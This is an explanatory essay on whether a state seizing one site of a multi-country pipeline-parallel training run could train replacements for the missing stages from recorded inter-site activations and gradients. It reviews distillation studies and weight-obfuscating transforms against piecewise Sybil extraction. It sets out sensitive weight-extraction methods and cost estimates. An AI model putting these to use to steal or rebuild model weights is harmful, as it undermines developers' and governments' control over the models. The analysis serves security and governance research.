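# Training replacement model stages from recorded inter-site activations and gradients

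## What crosses between sites in a pipeline-parallel run

A large language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) and uses its weights to compute a new list for the next layer. Training adjusts these weights, and anyone who has all of them has the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, too many for one processor to store, so developers spread training across thousands of processors, sometimes at more than one site.

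Pipeline parallelism is one way to spread a training run across sites. The developer divides the model's layers into consecutive blocks, called stages, and puts each stage at a different site. The sites exchange intermediate results at the boundaries between stages, and each needs only its own weights. If the stages are in different countries, no country holds the whole model.

Suppose a country seizes the data centre on its soil, the host site. It gains the weights of one stage, but the other stages are at other sites. It can also record everything that enters and leaves the building. Could it use that record to train replacements for the missing stages or, failing that, to recover the training text?

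Proposals for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, already address the fear of a host state. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a project with nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technique proves feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill particularly worries that the United States might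 take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The note is work in progress, and he expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

Splitting a training run by layers might fill a gap in the proposal, which does not include such a split. Encrypted shares protect weights in storage, but during training, processors need weights they can compute with. If every data centre keeps a working copy of the whole model, a state that seizes one data centre may not need anyone's share to use the model.

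### One sentence through three sites

Suppose a 60-layer model is split into three stages of 20 layers, at sites A, B and C, and the training text is "The ferry leaves at nine", with each word counting as one token. Site A turns each of the five tokens into a starting vector, runs the vectors through layers 1 to 20, and sends the five resulting vectors, called activations, to site B. Site B runs them through layers 21 to 40 and sends five new vectors to site C, which runs the remaining layers. At each position, C's last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. C completes the forward pass by comparing those probabilities with the word that came next in the text ("leaves" after "The ferry") and computing the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the right words a low probability.

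The backward pass runs from site C to site A and finds how each weight should change to lower the loss. C works back from the loss through its own layers to the activations it received from B. For each number in those activations, it computes how fast the loss would rise if that number rose. These rates are the activation gradient. C sends them to B, which works back through its 20 layers and sends A the activation gradient for B's own input. A then works back through its own layers. One set of vectors therefore goes forward across each boundary, and one set of the same shape comes back. No weights or words cross in this exchange, although C needs the words as targets and must get them by some route.

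The vectors in real models are long. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025), a study of training across data centres, gives a width of 16,384 numbers per token for Meta's Llama 3 405B. At that width, the message for the ferry sentence contains 81,920 numbers. Meta trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the message for one such sequence contains 134 million numbers, or about 268 megabytes at two bytes each.

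If the system processed only one sentence at a time, two of the three sites would always be idle. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting each training step's batch into micro-batches and feeding them in one after another, so that site A can start on the second while site B works on the first. In a common schedule called 1F1B, each stage alternates between one forward and one backward pass. Some idle time remains, and some schedules reduce it further by giving one site several separate blocks of layers.

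In synchronous training, every micro-batch in a step runs through the same weights. Each site updates its weights after the last micro-batch, so it computes a slightly different function in the next step. Matching a recorded activation with another message later requires knowing both its micro-batch and its step.

### The backward message in symbols

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, a paper on detecting sabotage in pipeline training, write the model as a composition of stages. Let h₀ be the input tokens, and let θₖ be the weights of stage k. Then

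hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁; θₖ)

where hₖ contains the activations for the whole sequence. In the example, A sends h₁ to B and B sends h₂ to C. Write L for the loss and gₖ for the gradient of L with respect to hₖ. The chain rule of calculus gives the message that stage k sends backward:

gₖ₋₁ = Jₖᵀ gₖ

Here Jₖ is the stage's Jacobian, the table of how fast each number in the output hₖ changes with each number in the input hₖ₋₁. The superscript T means that the table's rows and columns are swapped.

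The Jacobian Jₖ covers the whole sequence at once. A sequence of s tokens with d numbers each forms one vector of sd numbers, so Jₖ has sd rows and sd columns. It can't be reduced to a separate d-by-d matrix for each token because attention mixes tokens. For example, the output vector for "nine" depends on the input vectors for "ferry" and "leaves". The backward message for "ferry" therefore sums contributions from "ferry" and every later token.

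The product does not determine Jₖ. For the ferry sentence, Jₖ has 81,920 × 81,920 entries, about 6.7 billion. Some are zero by design, since a token's vector cannot depend on later words, which leaves about 4 billion unknowns. An observer with both gₖ and gₖ₋₁ has only 81,920 equations. For example, suppose the activations were just two numbers and the gradient from the next stage were (1, 1). A Jacobian with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) would give the product (3, 3), but so would one with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), along with infinitely many others.

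The Jacobian depends on the activations that entered the stage, so a second sentence gives equations about a new Jacobian rather than more equations about the same one. All these Jacobians derive from the weights θₖ, which stay fixed until the next update. Each recorded product therefore constrains the weights, but nobody can recover the layers directly from these constraints, even with many products.

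If a state at site B has g₂ for the ferry sentence, it can estimate how a change to h₂ would have affected the loss, provided the change is small. It multiplies each number's change by the matching entry of g₂ and adds up the results. By the formula, g₂ is J₃ᵀg₃. Site C computes g₃ from its own predictions and the true next words, and has no reason to send it anywhere. g₂ therefore depends on both C's layers and the training text, and B's operators see only their combined effect.

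### Weight gradients

People often say "the gradients" without saying which, and for a state with a recorder the difference matters a great deal. The activation gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to what a stage receives or outputs. The weight gradient is the derivative with respect to the stage's own parameters:

∂L/∂θₖ = (∂hₖ/∂θₖ)ᵀ gₖ

Both calculations start from gₖ, but Chen and colleagues schedule them separately. The activation gradient is urgent because the previous stage can't continue with that micro-batch until it arrives. The site can compute the weight gradient later, during a gap in the schedule, because that gradient is needed only for the update at the end of the step.

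Weight gradients and activation gradients also differ in shape. A weight gradient has one number per weight, summed over every token in the batch, so its size doesn't depend on the amount of text. An activation gradient has a separate vector for each token of each sequence, so it is far more detailed about the text, but it has no entry for any individual weight.

In the three-site example, each stage exists once, and its weight gradient never leaves its site. Large runs keep several copies of each stage, which process different text in parallel and must pool their weight gradients to stay identical. In the arrangement that Chen and colleagues describe for pipelines across data centres, all copies of a stage sit in the same data centre, so they pool their weight gradients without sending them between sites. A host state would then have weight gradients for the one stage whose weights it already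 holds and none for the missing stages, unless the developer placed copies of the same layers at different sites.

### Data parallelism, where every site has the whole model

In data parallelism, every site holds every layer, and the developer divides the text instead of the model. Site A trains on the ferry sentence while site B trains on another sentence. Each site computes a weight gradient for the entire model, then the sites average these gradients and all make the same update. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, data-parallel workers send only weight gradients, while pipeline workers, which hold individual layers, send activations and activation gradients.

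A state that seizes a data-parallel site and can access its machines' memory has all the weights, so it has no missing stages to rebuild.

One family of methods makes the exchange less frequent. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers developed for slow links, each site trains alone for a number of steps and then sends the change in its weights since the last exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) describes a newer version in which each site sends its weights in fragments to a central synchroniser without waiting for the others. The fragments are portions of the model sent at different times, and every site keeps all of them.

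### How developers divide runs between data centres

Public accounts of training across data centres mostly describe data parallelism between the sites. Pipelines are common, but developers run them inside a cluster. *NIXT* (2026), a paper on monitoring the traffic between processors, describes training NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 processors in one cluster, with the model split into eight pipeline stages between machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar arrangement at Meta, with pipeline and data parallelism as the two outermost ways of dividing the work within a large cluster.

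Google has the longest public record of training models across data centres. For the largest model in *Gemini* (2023), it connected groups of processors in several data centres, split the model within each group, and used data parallelism between groups. It used the same approach for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with synchronous data-parallel training over several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. Decoupled DiLoCo relaxes the synchronisation but still trains full copies of the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reports one test of this method in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, using 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training would have needed.

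NVIDIA used the longest dedicated link in these accounts to train Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 processors, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, yet training ran at over 96% of single-site speed. The run used data parallelism between the sites, so the link carried a pooled weight gradient, though NVIDIA's engineers also consider pipeline parallelism suitable for long links.

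*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind Llama 4. Groups of processors each train a full copy of the model and combine their weight gradients at the end of every step, through an exchange that Meta designed to run between buildings. Pipeline messages may cross from one zone of a data centre to another. Meta's scheduler also lets users choose the network level at which each kind of division happens, up to whole data centres, so the software would permit a pipeline to be split between buildings.

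Even that would not put the stages in different countries, since Si and colleagues are writing about nearby buildings. Meta's newer cluster, Prometheus, has hundreds of thousands of processors in many buildings, all in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta trained its Muse models (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Prometheus*). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* plans a hypothetical run over distant sites that follows the same pattern as Google's, with data parallelism between data centres and pipelines within each.

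Chen and colleagues think data parallelism is generally the wrong choice between sites. They compare how much data each method sends over the link. In a pipeline, the volume depends on the sequence length, the width of the activations and the number of copies running in parallel. In data parallelism, it depends on the number of weights. For Llama 3 405B, with 128 copies, the weights outnumber the activations by about 24 to 1. For DeepSeek-V3 the ratio is about 182 to 1, because that model is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers contains many alternative blocks of weights, and a token uses only a few of them. The extra blocks add weights without widening the activations. As more developers build models this way, the case for a pipeline between sites gets stronger.

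Those ratios overstate the advantage because they count only one sequence per copy. A step with sixteen micro-batches sends sixteen times as many activations, and as many gradients come back, while weight gradients cross once per step.

Delay is the harder problem. Every micro-batch crosses the link in both directions, and Chen and colleagues show that in a 1F1B schedule the total waiting time grows in proportion to the number of micro-batches. Their schedules, which take the delay into account, cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with conventional pipeline schedules using the same memory. They measured bandwidths of 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second between cloud regions, with delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds. At 5 gigabits per second, the 268-megabyte message for one Llama sequence takes more than 0.4 seconds to send, compared with about a hundredth of a second over a dedicated 200-gigabit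 link.

Large runs suffer breakdowns constantly. When one of Meta's groups fails, the others carry on because each has the whole model. In a pipeline with each stage at only one site, the loss of any site stops the run. Engineers would have good reason to accept heavier traffic between data centres under one owner to avoid that.

The clear exception is work on models that no participant could hold alone. Pluralis, the company where Dolatabadi and colleagues work, used a pipeline to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer-grade processors around the world. Strangers' machines sent each other activations and activation gradients. In their work on sabotage, Dolatabadi and colleagues route all such messages through trusted checking machines, which keep running averages of the messages and need only ordinary CPUs. Inspecting this traffic as it passes evidently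 takes little computing power, though storing all of it would be harder. They also assume that honest workers run the first and last layers, because those layers handle the users' data and compute the loss.

A model of 7.5 billion parameters is small by current standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised training is growing about twentyfold a year, but forecasts that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as a frontier developer this decade. That forecast is about volunteers and small firms. Governments that pooled large data centres would have the processors and could pay for dedicated links, so whether they ran a pipeline between countries would mostly depend on how much speed and reliability they were willing to give up.

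## The case that recorded traffic is enough to rebuild the missing stages

Training a model from text is hard partly because text provides only one correct next token at each position. Matched pairs, which record what went into a missing stage and what came out of it for the same tokens at the same training step, provide much more guidance. At the width of Llama 3 405B, the ferry sentence supplies five next words to predict, but 81,920 correct numbers for the output of a single stage. Many of those numbers are related, so they don't carry 16,384 times as much information, but they still show exactly what the stage should have computed.

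Optimists argue that the original developer has already found, at great expense, what each stage should compute, and that the recorded traffic provides many examples of it. Because the recordings match each stage's inputs with its outputs, the stages can also be trained separately. A state that lacks 40 of 60 layers can have two teams each fit a 20-layer stage at the same time, whereas ordinary training has to adjust all the layers together. A 20-layer network should also be easier to train than a 60-layer one, because each correction passes back through fewer layers.

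This argument assumes that the state has matched inputs and outputs for every missing stage. This is a strong assumption because a recorder at one site may capture only a stage's input or only its output, and the stage changes with every training step. The argument is still worth considering with that assumption granted before turning to these problems.

### Fitting one stage

Say the state holds site A and lacks site B's stage. The matched pair is then h₁ and h₂, the activations that enter and leave B's stage. Write r for the replacement stage and φ for its weights. Layer-wise distillation means searching for weights that make r(h₁; φ) as close as possible to h₂. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, used this method at NVIDIA to make large models cheaper to run. They measure closeness by the normalised squared error:

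ℓ = ‖r(h₁; φ) − h₂‖² / ‖h₂‖²

The double bars with the superscript 2 mean the sum of the squares of all the numbers inside. A perfect replacement scores 0, and one that always outputs zeros scores 1. If the correct output is (3, 4) and the replacement gives (3, 3), the squared error is 1 and the squared size of the correct output is 25, so the score is 0.04. The division puts all layers on one scale. Without it, the error depends heavily on the layer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) found this in *LaDiMo* when they fitted replacements in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

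A low score can mislead, though, because a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so its output often resembles its input. If a stage turned (3, 4) into (3.3, 4.4), a replacement that returned its input unchanged would score about 0.008. The state would need a much lower score than that before it could claim to have rebuilt the stage.

In each training step, the state runs a batch of recorded h₁ through the replacement and compares the result with the recorded h₂. It then backpropagates the error through the replacement's own layers and adjusts their weights. This requires no training text, next-word predictions or messages from site C.

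*Pipe-BD* (Jang, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a live version for image models that closely resembles a tapped pipeline. Each of four processors holds a block of the original model and a new block trained to imitate it. The processor receives activations from the one before, runs the original block and sends the output onward. It then runs the new block on the same input, compares the two outputs and updates the new block immediately, without waiting for the other processors, because no new block depends on the weights of another. The arrangement ran 2.4 to 7.4 times as fast as earlier methods. A state with a recording would not need the original blocks, since it would already have their outputs.

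Training from stored activations also works at large scale. *LoLCATs* (2024) gives an already trained language model a form of attention that needs less computation, while keeping most of the model's weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method involved saving activations to disk and training groups of layers separately on them. A group of nine layers or fewer fits on one processor, while training all the layers together takes several machines. Smaller groups also lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about one point. This is a mild warning for a host state, because a pipeline stage may be 20 or 40 layers long and the traffic contains nothing from the layers between its two ends.

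### How much of the original the fitted blocks recover

The best-known numbers come from Puzzle. Bercovich and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a finished 80-layer model that they could run on any text. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the second of which processes each token separately. For each part of each layer, the researchers made several versions that needed less compute and fitted them to the original's outputs on 1 billion tokens, compared with the more than 15 trillion on which Meta had trained the original. A search program then picked one version of each part for each layer, which produced a model with 51 billion parameters.

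Before any joint training, this model scored 78.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 81.7 for the original. On MT-Bench, a set of graded conversations, it scored 8.67 out of 10, compared with 8.93. Averaged over the two tests, its performance was 96.6% of the original's. For a reduced version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, made the same way, the figure was 90.4%.

The fitting also didn't depend much on the amount or type of data. With a quarter of the tokens, the MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points, though MT-Bench fell from 8.98 to 8.51. When Bercovich and colleagues used only English books from Project Gutenberg, most of them literary, the model still scored 74.8 on MMLU. This would help a state that can't choose which part of a training run it records.

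But Bercovich and colleagues built these blocks from the original model's own weights, for example by removing the least useful channels of a feed-forward part or by averaging several attention heads into one. They also left much of the model at full size, including layers 16 to 42. As a control, they made a version by deleting parts of the original without any fitting, and it still scored 75.4 on MMLU. The surviving weights therefore account for most of the 78.4, and the fitted blocks added about three points. A host state would have no surviving weights in the missing stages.

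*Distill-then-Replace* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same strengths and limits. The researchers took three trained language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and fitted a more efficient attention module to every layer, using about 100 million tokens. This took eight hours on one processor for the largest model. They then swapped in the new modules one at a time, keeping whichever swap gave the best score on a chosen task. In 132 of 162 combinations of model, module and task, the best mixture roughly matched or beat the original, but these mixtures contained only 1 to 13 new modules. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to 5% during the search, they could swap 5 to 16 of the 28 attention modules in the 3-billion-parameter model. They kept all the original feed-forward parts. They do not state which weights the new modules started from.

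They could also leave the difficult layers alone and choose different ones to replace for each task, but a state that lacks layers 21 to 40 has to replace all of those layers, however difficult they are.

In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention in every layer of trained 12-layer image classifiers with Mamba or LSTM modules, which process tokens in sequence. These modules differ so much from attention internally that they presumably started from random weights, while the rest of each classifier started from the original weights. The researchers trained only the new modules for 200 passes through the images, then the whole classifier for another 100. With Mamba, the smallest classifier reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for the original. The largest, with 86 million parameters, reached 80.5%, compared with 81.8% for the original.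 Frontier language models are thousands of times larger, so a gap that grows with size is a bad sign for the optimistic view.

Which stage is missing probably matters too. When Ren and colleagues replaced three layers at a time with Mamba, replacing the last three did not lower the largest classifier's score, while replacing the first three lowered it by 0.4 points. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their Llama model, where replacing a single feed-forward part did less harm the later it came. They then replaced the feed-forward parts of the last 12 of 32 layers, starting from the original weights, and kept 97% of the MMLU score, though scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell sharply. On this evidence, it would be easier for a state holding site A to rebuild C's layers than for a state holding site C to rebuild A's.

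### Replacing several layers at once

In most of these studies, the researchers knew the correct output of every layer, or even of every part of a layer. A host state would know only what enters and leaves a whole stage. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) came closer to that restriction in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*. They took trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, removed consecutive layers containing about a quarter of the parameters, and replaced them with a single small network. They trained this network on 30,000 pieces of text to turn the activations that entered the first removed layer into those that left the last one. The network was either a feed-forward network that started from random weights or a transformer layer that started with the weights of the first removed layer.

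The repaired models kept 93% of the original performance on classification tasks and 77% on text-writing tasks. The 93% is probably an overestimate, because Chen, Hu and colleagues found that shrunken models get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. They also chose the layers that changed their input least, whereas a pipeline developer who divides a model into equal thirds doesn't select layers that way.

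In *From Layers to Submodules*, Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026) replaced attention and feed-forward parts of finished language models without using those parts' weights or any gradual training. They recorded the parts' inputs and outputs on about 8 million tokens, then calculated the linear formula that best linked them. Across ten models, replacing a quarter of these parts kept 84.6% of the accuracy but multiplied perplexity by 2.4. The best results from the earlier methods they tested, which replace an unbroken run of layers, were 81.6% and a factor of 4.3. When they replaced 37.5% of the parts with their own method, accuracy fell to about 73% of the original.

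In defence of the optimistic view, both groups wanted small substitutes, which can't do everything that eight large layers do. A state would build a replacement as big as the missing stage. But it would also need to replace much more of the model, including two-thirds of the layers in the three-site example.

### Starting from random weights

Recorded traffic can be enough only if a replacement stage can be trained without inheriting the original weights. Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*, found that this is possible, at least for small parts. They took a trained image generator with 28 layers and 675 million parameters and, in five of the layers, replaced the attention part with an identical one whose weights were random. They then fitted each part separately to stored activations from 8,000 images, which took less than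 half an hour per part on one processor.

The results are FID scores, which measure how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The original model scored 2.27. With random attention weights in the five layers, it scored 76.3, and fitting those weights brought the score down to 2.51. For the feed-forward parts, fitting lowered the score from 297 to 2.33, even closer to the original. The fitting used nothing from the erased parts except their recorded inputs and outputs, so this is the best evidence that such pairs can replace inherited weights.

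Inherited weights still help: in a direct comparison, Kim and colleagues reached a lower error with them than with random weights. Bercovich and colleagues also trained the full 70-billion-parameter Llama architecture from random weights on 10 billion tokens. It scored 23.4 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, while their 51-billion-parameter model scored 79.7 after the same amount of joint training. This shows that 10 billion tokens do little for a large model that starts from scratch. But Bercovich and colleagues do not appear to have fitted the random model block by block, so the result leaves open how much matched pairs would have helped.

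The parts in the image generator were far smaller than a pipeline stage. Each attention part had 5.3 million weights and each feed-forward part 10.6 million, and all of them sat inside layers that were otherwise intact. A third of Llama 3 405B has about 135 billion weights in some 40 layers. Nobody in these studies trained a whole, full-size stage of a language model from random weights to reproduce the original stage's outputs. That experiment is the most important missing evidence for the optimistic view, and it would not be expensive on an open model of a few billion parameters.

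### Joining the replacements

Replacement stages that work well individually may still fail together. The state fits each one to the original model's activations, but in the finished model, a replacement receives slightly wrong output from the replacement before it.

In a simple example, two blocks each take in and return a single number. The first original block doubles its input and the second triples it, so an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. The state's replacements each give an output that is 0.1 too high. They look fine when tested separately, since the first gives 2.1 and the second, given the correct 2, gives 6.1. When they are joined, the second receives 2.1, triples it to 6.3 and adds its own 0.1, giving 6.4. The error is now 0.4, and a third block like the second would raise it to 1.3.

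In general, let e₁ be the size of the first replacement's error and e₂ the size of the second's error on correct inputs. Let K be the most by which the second replacement can stretch the difference between two inputs. Then

joined error ≤ K e₁ + e₂

In the example, K is 3. If K were below 1, the second block would shrink the first block's error. Even when errors grow, they may not grow much relative to the activations. The error in the example rises from 0.1 to 1.3 over three blocks, but only from 5% to about 7% of the correct value, because the values also grow.

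*LightTransfer* (2024) gives a bound of this kind for real transformers. The error leaving a layer is at most the error that entered it, plus the change that this error and any replaced attention cause in the layer's own calculations. The incoming error appears in full because each layer adds to its input rather than overwriting it. This bound is a worst case, and in practice some errors cancel. But K may be large for a replacement that receives unfamiliar activations, because the state fitted it only to activations from the original model and nothing constrains its behavior on others.

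The image generator's score worsened from 2.51 with five refitted attention parts to 16.78 when Chandrasegaran and colleagues refitted all 28 and joined them. In language models, Xia and colleagues compared two ways of choosing ten attention modules to replace. The model scored 2.6 to 3.8 points lower when they picked the ten that looked most replaceable individually than when they tested each swap alongside the earlier ones. Next-word loss may also fail to reveal the problem. *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) reports layer replacements in two small language models, where one new layer barely raised the loss even though its outputs were far from what the later layers had trained on.

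The layers inside a replacement stage train together, so mismatches arise only at the boundaries between stages, and a host state would have few of these. The three-site example has two boundaries, compared with 28 separately fitted parts in the image generator. Longer stages are harder to fit but leave fewer places for errors to build up.

### How much joint training repairs

The usual remedy is to join the replacements and then train the whole model for a while. The table shows results from studies that report scores before and after this training. The Llama scores are averages of MMLU and MT-Bench on a 100-point scale (higher is better), and the image score is FID (lower is better).

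| Model | Original | Joined, before joint training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reduced to 51B (Bercovich and colleagues) | 85.48 | 82.55 | 85.10 |
| Llama 8B, reduced (Bercovich and colleagues) | 76.40 | 69.06 | 73.98 |
| Image generator, all 28 attention parts refitted from random weights (Chandrasegaran and colleagues) | 2.27 | 16.78 | 2.49 |

Joint training closed 87% of the gap for the larger Llama model and two-thirds of it for the smaller one. The larger model used 45 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what Meta used for the original. It reached 98.8% of the original's score after the first 3.7 billion tokens. The image generator needed a tenth of its training images. With only the 8,000 images from the first stage, its score improved no further than 11.26.

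Joint training did not fully make up for a random choice of blocks. Bercovich and colleagues assembled a model from fitted blocks picked at random from their collection. After 10 billion tokens of joint training, it reached 86.6% of the original model's score, compared with 98.6% for the carefully chosen set.

A bigger difficulty for the state is that the researchers still had the original model. During joint training, Bercovich and colleagues ran it beside the new one and trained the new model to match both its activations and its next-word probabilities. They also tested the two kinds of matching separately and together, in runs of about 5 billion tokens that started from the model scoring 82.55 in the table. Matching probabilities alone gave 83.07, matching activations alone gave 83.40, and matching both gave 84.16. Ordinary next-word training on text lowered the score to 77.83, almost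 entirely because the model did worse on conversation.

The state can't run the missing stages on new text, so it would have the original model's probabilities only if someone had recorded them. It would have activations, which did slightly better than probabilities in this test. But the researchers matched activations after every layer, and the state could match them only at stage boundaries. Plain text did poorly in the test, but it might do better for a state that also obtained the original training text. Bercovich and colleagues did not have that text and suspect that theirs differed too much from it.

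Another approach is to prepare the blocks for imperfect neighbours from the start. In *Modular Transformers*, Zhou, Le Bras and Choi (2023) trained new layers that each replaced two to six consecutive layers of T5, a text-to-text model. At every step they combined original and new layers at random, and gradually increased the share of new ones. At half the original depth, the model scored 29.4 on English-to-German translation, against 30.3 for the original.

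A state could imitate this with recordings. It would train each replacement stage to produce the recorded output, sometimes from the recorded input and sometimes from the output of the replacement before it. This would train each stage to correct the errors it will receive. The state would need only input-output pairs matched across several boundaries for the same tokens, not the original stages.

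## The case that rebuilding costs much of what a new model costs

In Pluralis's training runs, strangers hold individual stages of a model, much as a host site would. The company wants to sell access to these models, which it could not do if a participant could use recorded traffic to rebuild the missing stages with little computing power. Its researchers therefore aim for a model that many parties can train together but none can copy in full without using about as much computing power as the original training did.

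Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, calls this plan Protocol Learning. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes contributors who lend processors to a training run and receive credentials in proportion to their work. Anyone who wants to use the finished model needs a credential, so the contributors can sell theirs. They also run the finished model together, with its stages spread over their machines. A single data centre could run the same model more cheaply, so a participant who obtained all the weights could undercut the others, and nobody would have a reason to join the next run.

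Long's design goal is that extracting a usable model should take more compute than training one from scratch, but he did not claim in 2024 to know how to achieve this. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) describes extraction as a more complex form of distillation in which the adversary may also hold some of the weights, and leaves its prevention to future research. That description fits a host state well. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) gives the intuition behind the plan, that a model's value lies in its full set of weights and each participant has only a fragment. This is true, but it doesn't establish how much compute it would take to replace the other fragments.

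### The excludability ratio

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, turn the requirement into a number, which they call the excludability ratio:

E = C(M′) / C(M)

M is the original model, and C(M) is the compute used to train it. M′ is an attacker's copy that performs about as well, for example with a perplexity within 0.5 of the original's. C(M′) is all the compute the attacker uses to make the copy, including the work it does while taking part in the run. If the original took 1,000 processor-years and the attacker needs 600, the ratio C(M′)/C(M) is 0.6. The ratio is 0 for a thief who copies every weight directly and 1 for someone who trains a new model from scratch with the published code and data.

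The definition assumes that the attacker uses the cheapest method available. An experiment with one method can therefore give only an upper bound on the ratio.

Long and colleagues consider a ratio above 0.1 very likely to be out of reach for individuals and small coalitions, since a tenth of a huge training run still takes a huge amount of compute. A state that has seized a data centre has much more compute available. Suppose the three sites have equal computing power and the original run took 100 days. Working alone at the same efficiency, the seized site would need 300 days to repeat the whole run and 180 days at a ratio of 0.6. At a ratio of 0.1 it would need only 30 days, so protection that would stop a small coalition would delay this state by a month.

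### Collecting a model one stage at a time

The transforms in *Unextractable Protocol Models* address an attack in which a participant joins the run, copies the weights of the stage it receives, leaves, and rejoins under a new name, repeating this until it has held every stage. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, after the computer-security term for one actor posing as many.

Let p be the share of all machines that the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and N the number of times the system assigns machines to stages at random. The chance that the attacker collects every stage is

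[1 − (1 − p)^(RN)]^S

An attacker who controls 0.1% of the machines has a chance above 99.9% of being assigned every stage at least once, given ten stages, ten copies of each and 1,000 rounds of assignment. Early in training, weights change so fast that stages copied at different times would not work well together. A finished model's weights no longer change, so an attacker can take as long as needed to collect them while the network serves customers.

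### How the transforms work

The defence is to make the weights change all the time without changing what the model computes. Take the boundary between sites A and B. Let V be the last weight matrix in A's stage and U the first in B's. Write x for the row of numbers that A multiplies by V, so that A sends xV and B's first calculation gives xVU. At regular intervals, the two sites do the following:

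1. A generates a random invertible matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, and sends them to B.
2. A replaces V with VT.
3. B replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both sites discard T and T⁻¹.

The model as a whole computes the same function, because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. But the activations that cross the boundary are now xVT, the old activations xV in different coordinates.

A small example uses vectors of two numbers. Let V have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), let U have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let x be (1, 2). A sends (3, 2), and B computes (6, 2). Let T have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). T rotates every vector a quarter turn, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Its inverse has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

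After the change, A's matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and B's has rows (0, −1) and (2, 0). A sends (−2, 3) instead of (3, 2), and B still computes (6, 2). But if a thief copied A's stage before the change and B's stage after it, the old A would send (3, 2) and the new B would compute (4, −3) instead of (6, 2).

Each transform is applied on top of the earlier ones, so if the next one swaps the two numbers, A will send (3, −2) for the same input. To join A's original stage to B's current one, the thief now needs the product of both transforms, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. A participant learns a transform only if it is at that boundary when the change happens. Newcomers must also wait for two transforms before they receive a stage, so nobody can move between neighbouring stages fast enough to learn every transform in the bridge matrix.

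Transformer layers make the theft harder still. Each layer adds its result to its input, but the input arrives in the coordinates of one boundary and the output must leave in those of the next. The layer therefore needs an extra conversion matrix that depends on the transforms at both boundaries, so all the stolen stages must come from within three consecutive transforms. The chance of collecting such a set is about (N − 2)(3pR)^S. With the same numbers as before, this chance falls from near certainty to less than one in a trillion.

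### What the transforms cost

Long and colleagues mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a transform every 30 seconds, they estimate that running the finished model takes 3% longer, uses 0.1% more bandwidth and needs 10% more processor memory. After 10,000 transforms, the perplexity of two small language models changed by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors built up until the models were useless, but keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk prevented this.

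Training also works with the transforms, at least on small models. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens, applying a transform after every half-million tokens. The final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without transforms, and training took 1.6% longer. Matrices that stretched the vectors did worse. At the strongest setting, training became unstable and the loss ended above 5.

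These results depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns weight gradients into weight updates. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and each transform must convert those averages to the new coordinates. Muon, which Long and colleagues used, averages the gradients themselves, and that average is easy to convert. The more common Adam and AdamW also average the squares of the gradients, and squaring removes the signs. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squares, but after a 45-degree turn their squares differ, so the new average can't be computed from the old one.

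Pluralis does not appear to have used the transforms in its largest completed run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using the AdamW optimiser and machines from 330 contributors. It mentions the transforms as an extension of the system. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, which covers runs up to September 2026, does not list them among the research the system is based on.

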